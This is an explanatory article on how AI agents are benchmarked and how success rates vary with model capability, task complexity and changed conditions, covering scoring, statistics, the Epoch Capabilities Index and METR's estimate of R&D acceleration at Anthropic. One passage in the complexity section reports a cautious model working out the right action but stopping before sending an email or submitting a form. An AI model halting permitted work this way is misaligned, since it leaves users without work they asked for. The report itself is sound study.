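# How AI agents' performance changes with capability, task complexity and unfamiliar conditions

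## What is measured when an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, in which it acts through tools, receives the results and acts again. A language model on its own only produces text, but the loop lets it change a booking, repair a program or search a company's files. Researchers test how well an agent does such work by running it on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. They then report the share of attempts that succeeded.

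A more capable model usually raises the share of tasks an agent completes successfully, and more complex tasks lower it. The share tends to fall further under distribution shift, when the agent faces conditions that differ from those in which its developers trained or tested it. It is much harder to say how these effects combine than how each works alone. A shop that uses a benchmark score to decide whether to let an agent handle refunds is guessing at the combined effect, because its customers and software will differ from those in the test.

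### One task, from instruction to score

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the agent loop to planning, acting, observing and repeating. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service, shows one such cycle in full.

In one test, a language model follows a hidden instruction to play Yusuf Rossi, a customer who has received an order and wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. He wants everything dealt with in one go. The agent being tested runs on gpt-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It has a written policy and fifteen tools, most of them for looking up or changing the shop's records. Under the policy, the agent can call the exchange tool only once, so it must first find out every item the customer wants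 to exchange.

Rossi first says he wants to make a couple of exchanges. The model asks for his email address, he declines, and it calls a tool that finds his account by name and postcode. It fetches the order and then the list of keyboards. The shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured backlighting in stock, so Rossi settles for one without a backlight, and the model calls the exchange tool. This changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The thermostat comes up only after this. The model finds the right replacement, gets a second confirmation and calls the exchange tool again, but the tool returns an error because it accepts only orders marked "delivered". The model then hands the case to a human.

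A program then scores the attempt by comparing the final database with the one the correct action would have produced. Here, the correct action was a single exchange call listing both items. The two databases differ, so the attempt scores 0, even though the agent identified the customer, picked both replacements correctly and exchanged one of the two items.

Scoring of this kind is quick and repeatable, but it measures whether the agent satisfied the scoring rule, which only roughly matches whether it did good work. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could pass a task after issuing a return the customer never agreed to. Conversely, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking problem in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, but the test marked it as a failure.

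### Model, harness and environment

In the Rossi task, the model chose every message and tool call, including the premature exchange. The harness, which is the software around the model, gave it the policy and the tool descriptions, carried out its calls, returned the results and would have stopped the run after 30 actions. The environment was everything beyond the tools: the records, the functions that change them, and Rossi. The once-only rule belongs to the environment because the exchange function enforces it, though the harness gave the model a written copy.

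A score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, and the harness can have a large effect. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, sorted the public results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. Under one harness, Terminus 2, successive OpenAI models scored 35.2% (GPT-5), 54.0% (GPT-5.2) and 64.7% (GPT-5.3-Codex). GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.4% under another harness, SageAgent. Among the 20 models with results from at least three harnesses, the median gap between a model's best and worst harness was 13.6 points. The teams that submitted these results used their own prompts and budgets, so the comparison is not controlled, but a gap that large is hard to explain by those differences alone.

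The environment also affects an agent's score, even when the task stays the same. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* varied the computing resources available during Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs and found a 6-point gap between the best- and worst-supplied set-ups. Comparing models therefore requires keeping the harness and the environment the same.

### Success rate and repeated attempts

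The success rate is the share of attempts that meet the scoring rule. An agent rarely does the same thing twice, because the model picks its words partly at random and a small early difference can change the rest of the work. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran each of their agents ten times on the same 500 software repairs. An agent's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, so a gain of two or three points from a single run may be luck. Scores still varied at the setting that in theory removes the randomness.

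Repetition also allows two further measures. One-in-k success is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and all-in-k success is the chance that every one of them does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

- one-in-k success = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- all-in-k success = p^k

An agent that succeeds on 75% of its attempts has a 98% chance of at least one success in three attempts and a 42% chance of three in a row. The first measure is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones, but Yao and colleagues introduced the second for cases like a shop serving thousands of customers, where each customer gets only one attempt.

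These formulas hold for a single task, and applying them to an average over many tasks gives wrong answers. Suppose one agent succeeds half the time on every task, while another always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest. Both have a success rate of 50%, but the average chance of solving a task three times in a row is 12.5% for the first agent and 50% for the second.

Agents that pass the same share of single attempts can differ in how consistently they solve each task. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 each passed 29% of single attempts, but GLM-5.2 passed all eight attempts on 16% of tasks and Kimi K3 on none. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 69% of single attempts. It passed 87% of tasks at least once in eight attempts and 44% all eight times. If every task had carried the same 69% chance, it would have passed only about 5% of tasks all eight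 times, so it must be solving a large share of the tasks almost every time. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap between tasks solved at least once and tasks solved every time. They ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, and the small model Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of them at least once and 11% every time.

Researchers estimate these figures from a limited number of attempts by counting groups of attempts. If an agent succeeds in three of four attempts, there are six possible pairs of attempts, and three of them contain only successes, so the estimate of all-in-two success is 50%. Squaring the observed 75% success rate would give 56%. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that the squared figure is too high on average because a chance overestimate of the success rate raises its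 square, or any higher power, by more than an equal underestimate lowers it.

### Confidence intervals

A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that accounts for chance. If a study were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the resulting 95% intervals would contain the true value. If an agent tries 100 different tasks once each and solves 60, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is the square root of 0.6 × 0.4 / 100, or 4.9 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of 60%, from roughly 50% to 70%.

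Running each task many times narrows this less than one might hope. For M tasks with N attempts at each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the average success rate, which is the square of its standard error, as

(τ² + q/N) / M

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across tasks, and q is the average variance of a single attempt. Adding tasks reduces both sources of error, whereas adding attempts at each task reduces only q/N. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each, the average success rate was 48%, with a standard error of 7.3 points. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks gave a misleadingly small standard error of 2.5 points. The 7.3-point error is the right one for claims about tasks of that kind in general. If the claim concerns only those 20 tasks, extra attempts can make the estimate as precise as needed.

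Even large tests can fail to separate models with similar scores. Li and colleagues made 10,140 attempts with each model, and Claude Opus 5 scored 66.5% while GPT-5.4 scored 65.4%. The standard errors were 1.9 and 1.6 points, so they treat the two models as level overall.

### Three questions about one function

The probability of success, p, is a function of three quantities, with the harness held fixed:

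p = f(capability, complexity, distribution shift)

Capability means a model's general ability, estimated from its size, its training compute or a score fitted across many benchmarks. The estimate has to be independent of the test being analysed, or "more capable models score higher" would be true by definition. Complexity covers the features of a task and its environment that make success harder, such as length, the number of tools and hidden information. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* uses the time a skilled person needs for a task as a stand-in for its difficulty. It summarises each agent by its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human time, that the agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate.

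Complexity and shift are easy to confuse. The task would have been more complex if Rossi had wanted a third item exchanged. Renaming the shop's exchange tool would have made the task less familiar without changing the work involved.

Three separate questions can now be put to the function:

- Do stronger models score higher, on the same tasks under the same conditions?
- Do their scores fall more slowly as the tasks become more complex?
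- Do they lose less when the conditions change and the complexity does not? This loss is the robustness gap.

People often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to another, usually by taking a high score as a sign of robustness. The hypothetical success rates below show why this is a mistake.

| | Simple task | Complex task | Simple task, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 60% | 20% | 50% |
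| Stronger model | 90% | 70% | 75% |

The stronger model scores higher in every column. Its score drops less than the weaker model's when tasks are more complex (20 points against 40), but more when conditions change (15 points against 10). The stronger model is still the better choice for a buyer, but a forecaster who assumed that the robustness gap shrinks as scores rise would be wrong about this pair.

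Yao and colleagues found a real case of the same pattern when they removed the written policy from the agents' instructions. On airline tasks, where the rules are intricate, gpt-4o's score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, and the weaker gpt-3.5's fell from 10.8% to 9.6%. They attribute the difference to gpt-4o having followed the rules some of the time, while gpt-3.5 could not make use of them and so had little to lose. On retail tasks, where the rules are close to common sense, the losses were 4.4 and 5.5 points, too close to rank on 115 tasks. The experiment shows that a model can lose far more than a weaker one and still score higher, but it is not a pure test of robustness, because removing the policy also takes away information the agent needs and makes the task harder.

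The apparent size of a drop in performance also depends on the scale. Changes in percentage points are hard to compare near 0% and 100%, because a model that scores 10%, for example, cannot lose 15 points. Many analysts therefore use log-odds, which have no upper or lower limit. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. A success rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of 0, 90% to about 2.2 and 10% to about −2.2.

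Which model looks more robust can depend on whether losses are measured in percentage points or log-odds. Suppose a weaker model's success rate falls from 50% to 40% and a stronger model's falls from 95% to 90%. The stronger model loses half as many points (5 against 10) but nearly twice as much in log-odds (0.75 against 0.41), because its failure rate doubles while the weaker model's rises by a fifth. Points are the natural unit for counting lost tasks, and log-odds for measuring how much the odds have worsened, so a claim that stronger models are more robust means little unless the scale is given. On the airline tasks, gpt-4o lost more than gpt-3.5 on both scales, with log-odds losses of 1.4 and about 0.1 respectively.

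Two other problems can make comparisons on either scale misleading. One is a ceiling effect, where strong models solve nearly all of a test, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. The other is a change in the task mix (the shares of tasks of each kind and difficulty), which can shift the average even when the agent's chance of success on each task stays the same.

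## Capability as a measuring axis

Researchers can't measure a model's capability directly, so when they graph success against capability, they use one of four proxies for the horizontal axis: the model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it), the amount of computation its developer used to train it, its release date, or an ability score fitted to its results on many benchmarks. Other factors also change along each of these axes, and their effects are easy to mistake for effects of capability. Two of these factors are post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent, and the reasoning budget, which is how much reasoning a model may write out before it answers or acts.

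| Axis | What stays roughly constant | What can change along with it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter count within one model family | Developer, training data and method | Price, speed, details of post-training |
| Training compute | The unit of measurement, across all developers | Data quality, training method, post-training |
| Release date | Nothing | Size, compute, post-training, reasoning budget, harness, price |
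| Fitted ability score | Overall performance on the chosen benchmarks | Reasoning budget, harness, price, tuning to benchmarks |

Parameter count gives the cleanest comparison when one developer has trained several sizes of a model on much the same data, so researchers use it to test whether larger models cope better with altered tasks. It means little across model families, since a well-trained small model can beat a badly trained large one. Training compute puts every family on one scale, but it measures the computation used in training rather than the capability that resulted. Compute figures are also hardest to find for the models people most want to compare. According to a comment under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, they are much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones.

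Release dates are the most convenient axis because they are public, but they are also the worst controlled, since a plot of scores against dates looks the same whatever caused the improvement. In early 2026 the AI developer Anthropic reported unusually high scores for a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible reasons. Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, it might have increased its training compute by an unusual amount, or AI might have made its researchers more productive. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that the model was about five times larger.

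### Item response theory

The fitted ability score comes from item response theory, which exam designers developed to compare students who had sat different papers. Its usual form gives the probability of success on a test item as

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, or slope, which sets how sharply the probability of success, P, rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Equivalently, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b), so each extra point of ability adds a fixed amount, a, to the log-odds on that item.

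Epoch AI, a research group that collects benchmark results, illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ability of 150 is 4.6 points above that difficulty. Its log-odds on WeirdML are 0.08 × 4.6, or 0.37, which corresponds to a score of 59%. On ARC-AGI they are 0.97, which corresponds to 72%. A model with an ability of 140 would score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. Raising ability from 140 to 150 therefore adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 47 on ARC-AGI, which makes the same improvement look more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

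### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's index applies this formula to whole benchmarks, treating each as a single item. Many scores are missing. Developers move to harder benchmarks as models approach the maximum score on older ones, so two models released years apart may have no benchmark in common. The index compares them through other models that were tested on both the older and newer benchmarks.

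Suppose an old benchmark and a new one each have a slope of 0.1. Model A was tested only on the old one and model B only on the new one, and both scored 50%. Model C was tested on both. It scored 88% on the old benchmark, which is log-odds of 2 and puts it 20 points above that benchmark's difficulty. It scored 27% on the new one, which is log-odds of −1 and puts it 10 points below. The new benchmark is therefore 30 points harder than the old one, so model B is 30 points more capable than model A even though their scores are the same.

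Epoch makes this inference for 41 benchmarks at once by finding the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and gives every other model a margin of error relative to those two. For instance, OpenAI's o1 scores 142.7, with a 90% interval from 140.9 to 143.7.

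A single number can measure capability only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the rest. Epoch AI found strong agreement in how benchmarks rank models, but the agreement is not complete. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives each model four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, so no single difficulty rating fits both people and models.

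The index also depends on the conditions under which people ran the benchmarks. Its upper anchor is GPT-5 at the medium reasoning setting, and the same model would earn a different score with a different reasoning budget or harness. For a model scoring near 50%, the 13.6-point median gap between harnesses that Guo and colleagues found would correspond to about 3 index points at ARC-AGI's slope and 7 at WeirdML's. The index would move by that much only if the gap recurred across most of the benchmarks. An analyst who wants to use the index to explain success on an agent benchmark needs to check whether that benchmark is one of the 41 in the index and, if so, refit the index without it.

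### How well ability scores predict agents' results

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto popularized the idea of predicting agents' performance from a shared ability score in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They reduced the standard benchmark results of about 100 public models to a few underlying dimensions. They assumed that model families differ only in how efficiently they turn training compute into capability, which let them fit one curve across many families without training any models themselves. Results on simple benchmarks with no agent tasks predicted how well models such as GPT-4 performed as agents.

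That work preceded the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in September 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch's index, also puts models on a common scale, but its method doesn't require compute figures, so it can score closed models as easily as open ones. It uses the scores to forecast capabilities and look for accelerations.

The index's best-known use is to predict METR's time horizons. When Epoch AI launched the index, it observed that a gain of about five points went with a doubling of the horizon. Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, gives the same rule for the horizon at 80% success and says that it held among the models in METR's sample. Because METR chose which models to test, the rule may not hold for others, such as cheap models or those specialised for chat. Since September 2024 the highest index score has risen by 14 points a year, which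 under this rule would double the horizon about every four months.

Predicting results for models outside the fit is a harder test. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* related the logarithm of the horizon to Anthropic's own version of the index, using values read off a published plot. The fit explained over 99% of the variation in the 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, it predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, while Naam reports roughly 4 hours from METR's chart. The error is a little under half a doubling, which is small enough to help decide how long the next test tasks should be. The fit also predicted a 50% horizon of 40 hours, but METR could not check this reliably because its longest task takes 30 hours.

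The 99% is less impressive than it sounds because the models came from one developer, and two quantities that both rise steadily with time will correlate closely even if they have little to do with each other. METR also calculates horizons by fitting the same kind of logistic curve, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty, so the comparison is between two fitted ability scores. The agreement does show that models with high scores across general benchmarks also tend to do well on METR's mostly software-related tasks.

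### The argument about equal units

Under the five-point rule, equal steps on the index become equal multiples of the time horizon. Progress that looks like a straight line on one scale is exponential on the other, and at most one of them can be proportional to capability. In August 2026, Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argued that neither is. His argument has three premises:

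1. Benchmarks put models in order. A model that scores higher than another is probably better at whatever the benchmark tests.
2. Claims about speed need equal units. "Twice as fast" compares the sizes of two improvements, so a point at the top of the scale must stand for as much capability as a point at the bottom.
3. No measure of AI capability has equal units.

If all three are true, existing measures can show that models are improving but not how fast, or whether progress is speeding up.

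Simple arithmetic supports the premise about speed. Suppose a developer's models score 130, 140 and 155 in successive years. The gains are 10 and 15 points, so progress was 1.5 times as fast over the second interval. Converting the scores to time horizons that start at one hour and double every five points gives 1, 4 and 32 hours. The gains are then 3 and 28 hours, so progress was about nine times as fast. If points above 140 are instead worth two-thirds as much as points below it, progress did not speed up. The three models rank in the same order in each case.

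Lewis's argument depends mostly on the premise that no measure has equal units, which he defends for each measure in turn. Raw scores have floors and ceilings. Time horizons give a strange result when read as amounts of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes, so that single update would count as a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5.

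Lewis has a subtler objection to the index, which is that the size of each step in ability depends on the choice of a logistic curve. This curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as about equal to a rise from 88% to 95%, but the data do not require this curve. In a comparison he cites from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, the logistic curve explained 86.4% of the variation in scores, and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% explained 86.8%. The fit also assumes that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, only shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models.

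The Rasch model, a version of item response theory, has equal units in one sense, because it gives every question the same slope. Each additional point of ability therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds of success on any question. Lewis accepts this but replies that these units measure success at answering benchmark questions, and that how this success relates to capability is still unknown.

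He adds that benchmarks and models influence each other, because designers build tests that separate the current leaders. Benchmarks released from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test the mathematics, coding and step-by-step reasoning at which newer models excel. This could make the index rise faster even if the pace of progress has not changed. Three of the four metrics in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) showed acceleration, but they provide weaker independent support because the same effect could influence several measures at once. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data.

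One reply in the comments on his essay is that he asks too much of a measure. Early temperature scales also disagreed with one another, and engineers build models that predict the outcomes they need without waiting for the true scale. This is a good defence of using the index to forecast time horizons, but it does not justify saying simply that capability is growing twice as fast as before, because that is a claim about capability itself.

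Another reply is that, as Lewis himself concedes, a different curve would change small gaps between models but leave the broad trend much as it is. He also grants that capability is closer to being linear in the index than in some absurd transformation of it. So a modest bend in a trend may be an artefact of the scale, but the scale would have to be very distorted to produce a very large one.

Lewis's argument doesn't apply to comparisons of speed over the same interval. If one developer takes a year to get from 140 to 150 and another takes six months, the second is twice as fast however the scale is stretched or squeezed, because the size of the interval changes equally for both. The argument is sound against comparisons between different parts of a scale, which include nearly every claim that progress is accelerating.

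### METR's finding on Anthropic

In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a claim of this type. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a small team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff. According to the findings quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it said a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it.

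The interval understates how much the estimate depends on the analysts' choices. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the lower figure: the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The first would mean that part of the speed-up is not real, and the second would mean that the figure for all companies is a poor guide to Anthropic.

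The estimated acceleration also depends on the assumed shape of the trend line. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph under other assumptions. A sudden jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fit the data well. Starting the change ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview gave a ratio of 1.69. These alternatives still show a substantial acceleration, but it is smaller, and part of it is a single jump that may not recur.

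Lewis's objection applies fully here, because Anthropic's models before October 2025 were lower on the scale than its later ones. An acceleration of 1.9 would disappear if each later point represented about 53% as much capability as an earlier one (1/1.9). For the 1.4 estimate, the figure is 71%. The smaller distortion is quite plausible, given how much Lewis says the scale's benchmarks have changed. The larger one is harder to believe, though the scores don't rule it out. It is therefore fair to say that Anthropic's index scores rose about twice as fast after October 2025, but much less certain that its models' capability did.

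METR had evidence that does not depend on index points. Interviews and surveys of Anthropic's staff were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, although METR found such self-reports hard to interpret. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam summarises, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the speed-up. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because inputs include staff as well as training compute, and some researchers METR quotes named hiring as a major cause.

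Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

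## What makes an environment complex

An agent's environment can be complex in several ways, which can vary separately. The table lists six and shows how each appeared in Yusuf Rossi's attempt to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat.

| Part | What it counts | In the Rossi task |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent steps | Actions that need the result of an earlier action | The agent needs the account to find the order, and the order to find a replacement |
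| Tools | Functions the agent can call | Fifteen |
| Size of the state | Ways of arranging everything in the environment | The shop's records of customers, orders and products |
| Hidden or noisy information | Relevant facts the agent cannot see or cannot trust | Rossi mentions the thermostat only after the keyboard exchange |
| Change during the task | Events that invalidate an earlier plan | The first exchange alters the order's status, which blocks a second |
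| Dependence between services | Separate systems whose records have to agree | None, because the shop has one database |

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 580 office and customer-service scenarios, counts dependent steps in turns, each of which can include several tool calls. Calls that don't need each other's results belong to the same turn, and a new turn begins when a call needs the output of an earlier one. For example, to list a customer's orders from the past 30 days, an agent makes three calls in two turns. It looks up the customer and today's date in the first turn, then requests the orders from that period in the second.

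METR's human time measure combines all six parts into one number. This makes tasks easier to compare, but it can't show which part caused an agent to fail.

### Complexity and difficulty

Complexity is a property of the task and stays the same whoever attempts it, whereas difficulty is how likely a particular solver is to fail. A long task can be easy, and a short one, such as a river-crossing puzzle, can be hard.

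In the puzzle, several pairs of an actor and a manager must cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's manager unless the actor's own manager is there too. If the boat has four seats, one pair can ferry each of the others across in turn. Pairs stay together throughout, so no crossing breaks the rule, and 100 pairs can cross this way in 197 crossings. If the boat has three seats, two pairs don't fit, so some pairs have to separate and many of the possible crossings break the rule. Five pairs can still get across in 11 crossings, but finding the right sequence takes a search.

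In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave both versions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, ten times each. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and four seats without much reasoning, although that version takes about 18 times as many steps as the one with five pairs and three seats. It did worst on the five-pair version, even though it reasoned at greater length.

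Long, Du and colleagues (2026) show the same distinction in agents' work in *LiveClawBench*. They tested 17 models as personal assistants on 134 cases involving simulated email, calendars, shops and other services. They recorded which complexity factors each case contained, but they based its difficulty label on three runs of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They labelled a case easy if the average score was above 70 and hard if it was 30 or below. On the 69 easy cases, Kimi-K2.7-Code averaged 95.6 and Qwen3.5-27B averaged 47.1. Many of those cases would have been labelled medium or hard if the labels had been based on Qwen3.5-27B's scores.

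An agent's habits also affect how hard a task is. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked only ninth overall, which Long and colleagues attribute partly to caution. They say a cautious model may work out the right action but stop before sending the email or submitting the form. This habit makes tasks that require a lasting change harder, even for a capable model.

### Experiments that vary the parts

The simplest way to measure the effect of complexity is to enlarge a task without changing its rules. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) does this with two games. In one, an agent moves around a four-by-four grid containing four to seven boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves a stack of three to five disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Agents' average reward fell in both games as the number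 of boxes or disks increased.

They also measured the agents' control, meaning how much their actions determined the states they later reached, and compared it with the maximum the game allowed. The agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum in the larger games, so a shortage of useful moves does not explain their losses. Changing the harness to show the agent its three previous steps increased its control in the Tower of Hanoi. This made the game less difficult for the agent without making it less complex. These experiments used older models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the direction of the effects is more useful than their size.

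Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, built a harsher game called WildGrid. The agent has to collect three keys and leave through a door within a limited number of steps, such as 200. It sees only a five-by-five window, which can contain errors, and its moves sometimes fail. Some tiles have undisclosed effects. Hazards spread, conditions shift every 25 steps, and the game moves the agent to another square every 50. Each model played 50 games at each grid size, with these success rates:

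| Model | 6×6 | 8×8 | 10×10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48% | 40% | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 34% | 22% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50% | 28% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48% | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2% | 0% | 0% |

Every model did worse on the largest grid than on the smallest, but GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Pro did better at 10×10 than at 8×8. With 50 games, each figure has a standard error of about 7 points, so those two improvements could be due to chance. The average for the four stronger models fell from 45% to 33% and then to 31.5% as the grid grew. The results therefore suggest that performance drops between the small grid and the larger ones, but they don't show a steady decline with size.

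Enlarging the grid also changes more than one part of complexity. The usable area, which excludes the outer walls, grows from 16 squares to 64, so the agent's window covers a much smaller share of it. Games last longer too. GPT-5.2's wins averaged 35 steps on the smallest grid and 85 on the largest. A win of average length therefore included one shift in conditions on the smallest grid, but three shifts and a forced move on the largest.

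To separate the causes, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka turned off every disturbance except one and varied its strength. The results were erratic. GPT-5.2 won almost every game when the environment moved it every ten steps, and some models did better with moderate noise than with little. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest, plausibly, that forced moves can help an agent explore. The design is right for isolating causes, but they ran only five games at each setting, which is too few. Three wins in five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

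*Guardian Agent Bench* has more data but is less controlled. Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 78.2 in scenarios with one available tool to 62.3 in those with seven, and from 82.3 in scenarios that needed one turn to 51.2 in those that needed seven. Naik and colleagues conclude that planning over many steps is a greater obstacle than choosing among many tools.

The figures fit that conclusion but don't establish it. The scenarios with seven turns were different tasks from those with one, and they may also have offered more tools. Most scenarios needed only one to three turns, so the seven-turn score is based on relatively few cases. It is also unclear why one extra turn should add as much to the complexity count as one extra tool. Adding unneeded tools to otherwise identical scenarios would measure their effect more cleanly. A range that stops at seven also provides little evidence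 about agents that have dozens of tools.

Claude Opus 4.5 most often failed by leaving out a required call, which accounted for 46% to 48% of its failures. Calls in the wrong order accounted for about 1%. Naik and colleagues argue that stronger models tend to omit calls, while weaker ones choose the wrong tool or repeat themselves. GPT-OSS-120B doesn't fit this pattern. It was among the lowest scorers, yet omitted calls made up about 55% of its failures, a similar share to GPT-5.2 Pro's. The type of failure seems to depend on the particular model at least as much as on its general strength.

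### How complexity changes an agent's behaviour

Two kinds of complexity can lower scores by similar amounts but cause different mistakes. Long and colleagues compared cases with and without each of four factors. Average scores were lower by 11.6 points when a task depended on several services, 17.4 when the user left part of the goal unstated, 17.0 when conditions changed during the run, and 20.6 when the agent had to check whether its action had still worked after such a change. The last two figures rest on few cases, and all four comparisons are between different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

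Run records show that the stronger models took more steps when a task involved several services or began with corrupted data, which suggests that they noticed the extra work. When conditions changed partway through, agents often kept acting without adjusting to the new state. When the goal was partly unstated, their behaviour hardly changed, but their scores fell sharply. They carried out a sensible-looking procedure for the wrong goal. An operator who watches for long runs or repeated calls could catch some struggling agents but would probably miss those pursuing the wrong goal.

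Long and colleagues also looked for behaviours that distinguished the better models. Models that used the same tool many times in a row tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.58), and models that planned more tended to score higher (0.48). Checking results after making a change was more weakly correlated with score (0.35). With only 17 models, a correlation needs to be about 0.48 or stronger to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is reasonable for repetition, borderline for planning and weak for checking. These correlations also can't show whether training a model to plan more would raise its score.

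### Whether capability protects against complexity

Capability and complexity interact if the drop in performance from added complexity depends on the model's capability. Long and colleagues divided their 17 models into three groups by overall score and compared cases with none of their complexity factors to cases with two. The log-odds in the table are approximate because these scores include partial credit.

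| Group | No factors | Two factors | Loss in points | Loss in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5 models | 83 | 62 | 21 | 1.10 |
| Middle 6 | 79 | 55 | 24 | 1.12 |
| Bottom 6 | 61 | 43 | 18 | 0.73 |

The top group scored highest on both kinds of case, but its score dropped at least as much as the bottom group's on both scales. Greater capability therefore did not reduce the drop for these models. This is not a strong test, because the groups are based on scores from the same benchmark and the two columns contain different cases.

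Two models with similar scores on easy tasks can still differ more on harder ones, so testing only easy tasks can miss the difference. Qwen3.6-Plus scored 95.3 on the easy cases and GPT-5.5 scored 93.4. GPT-5.5 led by 67.7 to 57.3 on medium cases and by 22.0 to 13.2 on hard ones.

The kind of environment may also determine how much capability matters. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how five text environments would respond to an agent's action, given the history so far. Three of the environments, including a simulated household called ALFWorld, have limited contents and fixed rules. The other two, a shopping site and a collection of software tools, are much more open-ended.

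Models with about 1.5 billion parameters learned the main rules of the structured environments, and larger models did little better, while in the open-ended environments accuracy kept rising with size. The open-ended environments also needed more training data. About 20,000 recorded runs were enough for the structured environments, but the shopping site needed around 70,000, and accuracy on the tool collection was still improving at 160,000.

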